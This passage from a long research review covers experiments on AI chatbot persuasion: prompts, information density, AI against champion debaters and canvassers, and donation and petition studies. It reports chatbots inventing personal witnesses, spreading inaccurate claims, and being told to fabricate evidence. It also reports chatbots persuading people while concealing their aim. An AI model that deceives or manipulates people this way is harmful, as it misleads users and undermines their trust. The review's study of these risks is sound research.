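The storytelling instructions required the model to open with a short, sympathetic personal story about someone it had recently spoken to online, add emotional details, invite the user to share similar experiences, and include relevant facts. The models had no such person to describe, so the instructions in effect required them to invent witnesses, like those on Reddit.

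### What the storytelling prompt achieved

The table compares each set of instructions with the plain prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment, which used only large commercial models.

| Instructions | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the plain prompt | Claims per conversation |
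|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 pp | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 pp | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 pp | 12.0 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 pp | 6.9 |
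| Moral reframing | Tie the issue to the user's own moral values | −0.78 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then argue | −1.53 pp | 2.4 |

The average effect of storytelling was very close to zero, with a standard error of 0.23 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to +0.4. The average combines four rounds of conversations, in which storytelling did 0.64 points worse than the plain prompt, 0.75 better, 0.32 better and 0.80 worse. None of these four differences was statistically significant.

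The stories still persuaded people. The plain prompt moved opinions 8.34 points compared with the control group, so storytelling must have moved them by about the same amount. The information prompt moved them 10.60 points, or 27% more than the plain one. Even deep canvassing, the least effective of the eight, moved them nearly 7 points.

The gap between facts and stories is also small, at 2.3 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations if ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. This chatbot result falls between those of the meta-analyses by Xu and by Allen and colleagues, which compared stories with statistics in human messages.

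### Ten claims or twenty-five

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information prompt was the most persuasive because it made models state more facts. They call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts.

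Across the eight prompts, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Take one conversation with 10 claims and another with 25:

25 − 10 = 15 extra claims

15 × 0.30 = 4.5 pp

Using the interval's limits instead of 0.30 gives answers from about 3.5 to 5.7 points. A gap of 4.5 points would be large for this study, in which no strategy beat the plain prompt by more than 2.3 points.

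In the third experiment, every model made more factual claims under the information prompt than its average under the other seven prompts. If the rule held for individual models, with each claim adding 0.30 points, every model should also have been more persuasive under that prompt.

| Model | Extra claims with the information prompt | Gain expected at 0.30 pp per claim | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
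| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 7.9 | 2.4 pp | 1.8 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | 4.2 pp | 5.0 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 18.4 | 5.5 pp | 3.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | 6.7 pp | 2.8 pp |

The rule fits the first two models fairly well but fits Grok-3 poorly. Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 factual claims per conversation but produced less than half the expected gain. Perhaps each extra claim adds less when there are already many. Grok-3's claims were also the least accurate, and some users may have noticed the errors.

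#### Why the slope doesn't show that each claim persuades

The researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt changes many things at once. The information prompt also included instructions to explain complicated facts simply, use analogies, address misconceptions and present everything "clearly and authoritatively". An authoritative tone is part of a speaker's manner, and the confidence heuristic predicts that it would persuade people even if the number of facts stayed the same.

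The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but it also rests on only eight prompts, and its 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99 is compatible with almost any positive relationship. The norms prompt is a clear exception, since in the third experiment it produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain prompt and was slightly less persuasive. Many of its claims were presumably about how many people agreed with the position, so the kind of fact probably matters as well as the number.

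Participants' impressions fit the pattern better than the count does. After the conversation, people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". The average rating for each prompt correlated at 0.90 with the prompt's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as further support for the role of information. But these ratings are judgments of learning, and the lecture experiments showed that such judgments can rise without any gain in test scores. People who had just changed their minds might also have assumed that they had learned something.

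A better test would fix the number of claims in advance and vary it at random while keeping the tone the same.

### Gains that the count doesn't explain

One part of the study suggests that persuasion depended on more than the number of facts. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a user's opinion. Such a program is called a reward model. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

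This raised persuasion by 2.32 points in two open Llama models and enabled the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, to match or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of claims rose too. But it rose by only 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about a third of a point, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

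That might have been better-chosen facts, closer attention to what the user had just written, or a more appealing tone. If charisma in text contributed anything in this study, it probably did so here. Other researchers can't easily check because the conversations are private. The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average, possibly because their draft replies were similar and left it less to choose from.

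Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across the study's conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers. Information density is the best single explanation available, but it leaves much unexplained, especially for the open models.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But accuracy fell in many of the conditions where persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 78% for accuracy under the other prompts and 62% under the information prompt. It also made three times as many claims under the information prompt, so doubtful claims rose from roughly two per conversation to ten. Grok-3's accuracy fell from 73% to 45%.

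The false claims look like a by-product of stating facts quickly rather than the reason the chatbots persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up evidence whenever a fabrication might work better than the truth, its accuracy dropped by 2.5 points, and it became slightly less persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt, though not significantly so. This is a weak test because the drop in accuracy was small. But across the whole study, conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

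The researchers also estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, tailoring and training moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of which were inaccurate.

A lecturer could state that many facts in an hour but would have to know them beforehand, whereas a chatbot can produce them on any of 707 subjects, in answer to the objection a person has just typed.

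### Conversation, tailoring and time

Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking with the model. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Participants who talked with the models moved 2.9 points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 further with GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had not found interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their studies were smaller.

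The extra effect of conversation may come from length rather than the exchange itself, because a chatbot can say much more in nine minutes than fits into 200 words. To find out whether answering people matters, researchers would have to compare a conversation with a message of the same length and content. A lecture would then be the natural comparison, since it can be long but can't answer each listener.

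Tailoring messages to the participant added very little, increasing persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on top of the 8.5 points that models achieved without it. The tailoring models received the participant's opinion and reasons, and in the later experiments also details such as age, education and party. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no significant difference between tailored and untailored messages by GPT-4. The two results are compatible, because an effect of less than half a point would be easy to miss in a smaller study.

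A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The effect lasted less well than in the conspiracy experiments, where it was still there after two months. This may be because people who change their minds about taxes soon hear the other side again, but seldom hear new arguments for a conspiracy theory they have given up. The follow-up figure covers all the prompts together, so it doesn't show whether opinions changed by stories outlast those changed by facts.

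### Voters in three countries

In a second large project, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question about candidates for office. They ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (*Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 Nature Asia press release on the research).

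In the American experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Some chatbots discussed the candidate's policies and others the candidate's personality. Afterwards, people who had talked with the Harris chatbot favoured her by 2.9 points more on a 0–100 scale than people who had talked with the Trump chatbot.

The gap was significantly larger when the subject was policy rather than personality (p = 0.035). If equal numbers discussed each subject, the published regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality. This counts against the idea that voters care more about a leader's character than about the leader's policies. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the chatbot's own personality, because the same polite program was describing someone else in both cases.

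#### Chatbots without facts

The Canadian and Polish experiments bear more directly on style. Researchers told some of the chatbots not to use any facts, evidence or reasoned argument, but to provide a "succinct yet powerful narrative". These chatbots could still use analogies and metaphors, so several of the charismatic leadership tactics remained available.

| Country | Gap between the two candidates' chatbots, ordinary instructions | Gap without facts | Share of the gap lost |
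|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (1,530 people) | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 59% |
| Poland (2,118 people) | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 78% |

These numbers compare chatbots that argued for opposite sides, so each one alone presumably produced a smaller shift. Even so, metaphor and narrative without facts had some effect in Canada and perhaps a little in Poland, but facts and reasons accounted for most of the persuasion.

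The comparison puts style at some disadvantage, because a charismatic lecturer rarely gives up all content to be charming. The instructions banned rationality and critical thinking as well as facts, so the chatbots used fewer arguments that anticipated objections. They also had to discuss a politician's merits in generalities, which would handicap any speaker.

One of the Polish conditions comes closer to testing stories alone. Lin and colleagues found that its chatbots used much the same strategies as the ordinary ones but told fewer stories, because only the ordinary prompt asked for storytelling. The gap between the candidates' chatbots was 1.8 points smaller with fewer stories, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.3 points smaller to 2.7 points larger, so stories might have added something useful or nothing.

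Lin and colleagues also had language models score the conversations for 27 strategies. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. They add that about a third of the effect remained after a month, much as in the British study. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

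### An instruction that helped some models and hurt others

By the end of 2025, two large projects had produced similar findings. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) complicated those findings. Joshua Kalla is one of the two political scientists behind the deep canvassing experiments.

The researchers recruited 19,145 people for two experiments in August and November 2025 and tested seven models. The issues were whether the US federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's position afterwards, not their average rating, so an effect of 20 points means that this share was 20 percentage points higher than in the control group.

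Half the chatbots received a plain prompt, and the other half received the same information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used.

| Model | Effect with the plain prompt | Effect with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
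| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |

Averaged over all the models, the information prompt had no advantage. It nearly halved GPT-5's effect and also reduced GPT-4.1's. The evidence that it helped Claude and Grok is weaker. In the August experiment, a difference between the two prompts had to be about 3 points to be statistically significant, and both models' gains were well below that. The November estimates are even less precise.

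#### What the persuasive conversations had in common

To find out why, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini batches of conversations and asked it what might explain the differences in persuasiveness, which produced a list of ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then scored 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy, and a human assistant checked 100 of them.

The use of named sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people's opinions moved. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had by far the strongest positive relationship. Opinions moved less when the chatbot challenged people directly or dwelt on uncertainties and drawbacks. GPT-5 made unusually many calls to action under the plain prompt. The instruction to lead with evidence may have left less room for them.

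Preachers and campaigners also like to end with something for the audience to do, but these results don't show that this technique made the chatbots persuasive, because the chatbots weren't randomly assigned to use it. A chatbot might send a user to a petition after the user writes "All right, you've convinced me", in which case the change of mind came before the call to action. Chen and colleagues make the same point and treat these results only as associations. Lin and colleagues' analysis, in which calls to vote did poorly, is another reason for caution.

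The list also suggests how models try to persuade when nobody tells them how. With the plain prompt, they appealed more to morals and values and used less evidence. Storytelling isn't among the ten strategies. The chatbots may still have told stories, because GPT-5 mini searched for what set the more persuasive conversations apart, but storytelling evidently wasn't a conspicuous difference.

#### How both results could be right

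Chen and colleagues tested newer models than Hackenburg and colleagues did, and these may already use the right amount of evidence when told only to persuade. The choice of issues may matter more. Americans have argued about the minimum wage for years, and many have heard the usual figures. The British study covered hundreds of issues, including some that participants had probably never thought about. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which information about candidates moved voters more when they knew less about them. If so, facts persuade mainly when they are new to the listener.

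Chen and colleagues also criticise the experiments that barred chatbots from using facts. Forbidding a model to use evidence may make it perform worse in general, so the drop in persuasion may not be due only to the missing evidence.

The researchers also tested a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in which an advocate spoke in favour of the lower fees. It raised support by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the chatbots. The video had a human face and voice but lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words and could answer objections. The result shows that chatbots can be more persuasive than a standard campaign advertisement, but a gifted speaker with ten minutes would be harder to beat.

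### Whether the chatbots told their stories badly

Storytelling may have lost to facts because the chatbots told stories poorly. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the losing chatbots as ones "that tell good stories", but evidence that the stories were good is missing. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations to check whether the models had followed their instructions, and found that each prompt produced more of its own strategy than of any other. The grades measured how much storytelling there was, not how good it was, and the researchers advise treating them with caution because one AI was judging another.

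The setting also put stories at a disadvantage. Narrative transportation depends on staying absorbed in the story, but the model was instructed to keep inviting users to talk about themselves. Users also typed a reply every minute or so, which gave them regular chances to object. The researchers measured agreement with a policy, while in some research on human storytelling, stories did best at changing what people intended to do. A chatbot's story might do better in an uninterrupted page of text, or with a different goal.

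The third British experiment did not show that stories keep more people to the end, which is one of their suggested advantages. The dropout rate before the final opinion was 2.7% with a storytelling chatbot and 3.2% with an information chatbot, and dropout did not differ significantly between the prompts. This was a weak test, because participants were paid to finish.

The study shows no sign that better models got more out of the storytelling prompt, as they should have if lack of skill were the whole problem. Relative to the plain prompt, storytelling did worst in the third experiment, which used the most advanced models in the study. But those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

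The best support for the objection comes from deep canvassing. For human canvassers, exchanging stories worked where arguments alone did not. But a chatbot given a prompt based on deep canvassing did worse than one simply told to persuade. This may be partly because a chatbot that uses its first turns to ask questions has fewer left to make its case. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people may see an AI as less empathic than a human listener. They claim only that these strategies are less effective "as implemented by the LLMs" in their experiments.

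## AI against debaters and canvassers, 2025–2026

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited champion debaters and professional canvassers and paid them to win. Most of the human persuaders in earlier contests were amateurs recruited online, and in the experiments on prompts the chatbots competed mainly with one another. The research comes from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. It appeared in June 2026, and a revised version in November added a follow-up of up to ten months.

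The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. A website then paired them at random with an AI, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person. The two took turns typing, typically for six turns and 14 minutes, and the persuadees then rated the position again.

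The six AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In these three experiments, they all had the information prompt, which had done best in the earlier British study, while the humans could use any method they liked. The experiments therefore compare chatbots that give facts with people who were free to use charm, and don't test a chatbot that tries to be charismatic.

### Five groups of human persuaders

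The first group, 132 ordinary people recruited online, served as a baseline. The second came from a tournament the researchers ran beforehand, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over four rounds. Roughly the top tenth of them went on to face the AI.

The third group was 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and 11 had been continental champions. They voted on which positions to argue, and every other group had to argue the same ones. After coaching, 43 of them returned as the fourth group. The fifth group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

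The four best performers in each skilled group won between £250 and £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness as a share of the AI's. Someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
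| Tournament winners | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Canvassers | £140 | Topics 7 days ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Debaters | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached debaters | £30 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points and beat every human group by a statistically significant margin. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group.

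The lead held on all ten topics, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among people who knew less about the topic (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), which fits the suggestion that facts persuade mainly when they are new to the listener. Slightly fewer people dropped out of the AI conversations in the first two experiments, but the difference was too small to explain the result.

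#### How much individual talent mattered

An average could hide a persuader as exceptional as a gifted lecturer, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. Even the best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the AI did.

Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the statistical method behind these estimates pulls individual scores towards the group's average, which would make an exceptional debater look more ordinary than he or she was. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three scores were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such scores if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

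More surprisingly, the analysis detected no variation in persuasiveness among the debaters, and across the groups, persuaders in the same group typically differed by only about 0.7 points. Selection seemed to matter somewhat, since the tournament winners did 2.5 points better than ordinary people, although they also had better pay and more practice. But typed arguments about policy showed very little sign of whatever makes some speakers unforgettable.

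### Coaching the debaters

Chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and the researchers wanted to see whether debaters could do the same. The coaching tool let the debaters talk with the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. It could also show them what the AI would have written at any point in a past conversation. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions using the tool.

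After the coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

The improvement looks even smaller in the table because the table compares the uncoached debaters with the AI's average over three experiments. Against the AI in their own experiment alone, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

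### An AI held to human speed

Coaching could not make the debaters write as much or as quickly as the AI. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues paired some persuadees with an AI whose replies had to be as short and slow as a debater's.

Making it wait was easy. The program held back each reply for a random time that averaged 92 seconds. Making it write short messages was harder, because models that are told to write 51 words will often write 40 or 70. The researchers dealt with this by changing the instruction every day according to how the model had done so far:

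new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the target average length, M is the model's average length up to that day, and p is the share of planned conversations already collected.

Suppose that E is 51 words, and that after 40% of the conversations the model has averaged 60. The next target is

(51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 27 ÷ 0.6 = 45 words

If the model then wrote 45 words for the remaining 60% of the conversations, the overall average would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. If it instead overshoots again and writes 50, its average after 70% of the conversations is about 55.7, and the formula lowers the target to 40. The target keeps falling as long as the model exceeds it. The method controls only the average, so individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

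| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a reply | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

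This is much better evidence than the earlier correlations between facts and persuasion, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random and left the model and its instructions otherwise much the same. If the AI had won because it was more tactful or better understood what moves people, some of that advantage should have survived in 55-word messages. Conversation length doesn't explain the loss, since conversations lasted 6.4 turns with the restricted AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted one.

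The restriction changed both length and delay, though, so it's unclear which mattered. A chatbot that makes people wait a minute and a half may lose their attention as well as time to state facts. Short messages also leave less room for other ways of persuading, such as telling a story well.

#### Counting the claims again

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it gave more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and it predicted persuasion better than word count did.

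The plot shows claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 to 20 counts the same as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. This is sensible because at the earlier rate of 0.30 points per claim, 25 extra claims would add 7.5 points, but the unrestricted AI led the restricted one by only 4.2 points.

The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters fits this account less well. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, means that the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. If going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, then by the same logarithmic rule the restricted AI should have led the coached debaters by 3 to 4 points, which is well outside the confidence interval.

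So the debaters seem to have got more out of each claim. When the researchers included the restricted AI and adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Without the restricted AI, AI was 0.9 points more persuasive, which is compatible with no difference. Perhaps the debaters picked better facts, tied them together into a better argument, or were more likeable. If human manner added to persuasion in these experiments, it probably did so here, by a point or two.

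These experiments can't show whether people weigh the claims or are impressed by how many there are. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular person.

### What the results say about charisma

After each conversation, people rated their partner on several scales from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the ratings of the restricted and unrestricted AI.

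| What people rated | Change when the AI had to be short and slow |
|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments | About −11.8 points |
| How much they had learned | About −11.8 points |
| How well it understood them | −6.8 points |
| How much they enjoyed the conversation | −6.4 points |
| How human it seemed | +7.5 points |

The two ratings about information fell most, which supports the researchers' account. But the ratings for understanding and enjoyment also fell, by more than half as much, so the restriction made the AI less pleasant as well as less informative. People may also rate a partner lower on everything once they find its argument weak.

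In the last row, the restricted AI seemed more human than the unrestricted one but persuaded people less. This is the table's strongest evidence against the idea that AI must seem human to persuade.

#### Stories, values and listening

In 71% of conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Deep canvassers and charismatic speakers use much the same methods. The conversations that relied on these methods were no more persuasive than those led by information, and were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's.

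This result agrees with the experiments in which chatbots told stories and did no better than with a plain prompt. In some ways it is weaker evidence. The persuaders chose their own methods, and may have turned to stories when the facts didn't support them or the other person was stubborn. They also described their own conversations, and someone who remembers being a sympathetic listener may have typed mostly arguments. But the storytellers here were humans, several of them very skilled with words, so the result can't be explained by a language model having no life to talk about.

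#### Conviction

In the quiz with paid persuaders, words such as "absolutely" accounted for a small part of Claude's lead, which suggested that AI wins by sounding sure. The new experiments do not support that idea. The AI used fewer of these words than the humans did and fewer milder ones that strengthen a statement, though it hedged less. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for all three kinds of word, the AI's lead did not shrink.

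Counting words is a crude way to measure confidence. A message that lists six statistics without a "perhaps" can sound very certain even if it never uses "absolutely", and the information prompt specified an authoritative tone. But the simple version of the confidence heuristic, in which the more emphatic speaker is more persuasive, does not hold here.

#### Feeling taught by false claims

Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the people they tried to persuade could hardly tell. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

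*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people rated a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative than one that debunked it.

Here the chatbots go further than Dr Fox, whose later audiences mostly knew they had learned nothing. A false statistic gives a listener something definite to remember, and it feels the same as a true one, so the feeling of having learned is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's claims are true. A lecturer's audience has the same problem, but when a lecturer makes up a figure in front of 300 people, one of them may know better, whereas each person the chatbot tried to persuade was alone with it.

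### Debates in front of raters

In these experiments, the person being persuaded was also the opponent. A debate judged by onlookers is a little closer to a lecture, where the audience mostly watches. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) set Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models from the Reddit experiment, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates of six turns each. Five people judged each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

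The model won 51.2% of the time and had the sixth-highest average score among the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as them on most questions of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing the case was.

Raters thought the model was clearer and more formal than the human, but it was no more convincing. This is some evidence against the view that polish wins arguments, though clarity and formality are only part of a speaker's manner, and a formal speaker can be dull. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether that was the model or the human.

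The result is compatible with the AI's clear wins elsewhere. Llama 3.1 is older than most of the models that faced the champions, and the turns in a formal debate may have left it less room to outwrite its opponents. The average scores are also imprecise because they come from only a hundred debates, about five for each human, so its rank of sixth out of 21 could easily have been third or tenth.

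### Raising money for Save the Children

Agreeing with a policy costs nothing, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win the same prizes as before.

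The AI was Claude Opus 4.6. This time it was instructed to explain concretely what a single donation achieves, a method that had worked in an earlier experiment on political action.

| Persuader | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI's lead was 14.7p, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI raised the share of people who gave by 6.0 percentage points, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average.

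Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and better informed than the canvassers. This counts against the idea that chatbots do badly at deep canvassing because they seem less empathetic than a human listener. But these participants didn't know what they were talking to. They also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, so the ratings seem to reflect a generally favorable impression that came from being convinced.

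The result that AI was "more than 3x" as effective as the professionals (21.3 ÷ 6.6) calls for some caution. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the experiment overstates its result because the donations were fractions of a pound. In its usual work, the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, out of their own pockets. Giving away 40p of a bonus received a minute earlier is an easier decision, and nobody knows whether the AI would keep its lead if people had to pay with their own money.

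### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversation (median ten).

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at the follow-up | 95% confidence interval at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

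About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, a statistically significant difference but one too small to notice in a single person. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

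It is remarkable that a 14-minute chat still had any effect after most of a year, and this makes it less likely that people had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But about six-sevenths of the change had faded by then, and a lecturer whose influence on students faded that much would not be well known for changing lives.

Hackenburg and colleagues use the follow-up to test another possible explanation of the AI's success, that its long, instant messages gave people less chance to think of objections than a human's short, slow ones. If so, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans'. They did not, as the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but so little of either effect remained that these percentages are too uncertain to show much about how carefully people had been thinking. The follow-up was also not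 part of the original research plan.

### The experts who were missing

The human persuaders had to type, though few of them had learned to persuade that way. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of their messages, but it also forced someone who had prepared for 16 hours to retype every fact for each person.

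The debaters' rate of 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute. People usually speak at around 150, so in 14 minutes a speaker would say about 2,100 words, slightly more than the roughly 1,900 that the unrestricted AI wrote in an average conversation. If the AI led because it wrote more, much of its lead may be due to the humans having to type, and a human who could talk might recover it. Apart from any effect of voice and video on persuasion, this calculation is reason enough not to assume that the result from text chat applies to lectures.

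Debaters train to win arguments on either side of a motion, and canvassers train to get a decision from a stranger within minutes. The experts did not include lecturers, preachers or politicians, whose success depends more on holding a crowd's attention. Linch similarly distinguishes professionals from the very best humans, giving Bill Clinton's in-person political conversations as an example of the latter. Linch guesses that current AI falls between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention. This guess is based more on how little influence AI seems to have had in the world than on experiments, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that a debating champion is as persuasive as a human can be.

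The participants had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Gifted lecturers excel at getting attention, and an experiment that pays people for theirs doesn't test that skill. The unrestricted AI's messages were nearly 300 words long, and many people would presumably stop reading such messages if they hadn't asked for them.

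All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion happens between people who already know each other, such as friends or a doctor and a patient, and that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders their audience already trusts. The debaters had to earn trust from scratch in each conversation, without the weeks a lecturer has with a class.

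## From opinion to action, over weeks and outside the laboratory, 2025–2026

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to have a conversation and measured their opinion a few minutes later. A preacher or campaigner has to find an audience first, and wants people to act on the opinion. Chatbots have done well at getting paid participants to take small actions, but much worse when they had to wait for a chance to persuade or attract people to talk with them.

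### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of mother pigs. Each of the 14,779 British adults in the study first rated their support for one petition and the organisation behind it, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI argued for signing, without revealing that aim, in the treatment groups and discussed a neutral topic such as recycling in the control group.

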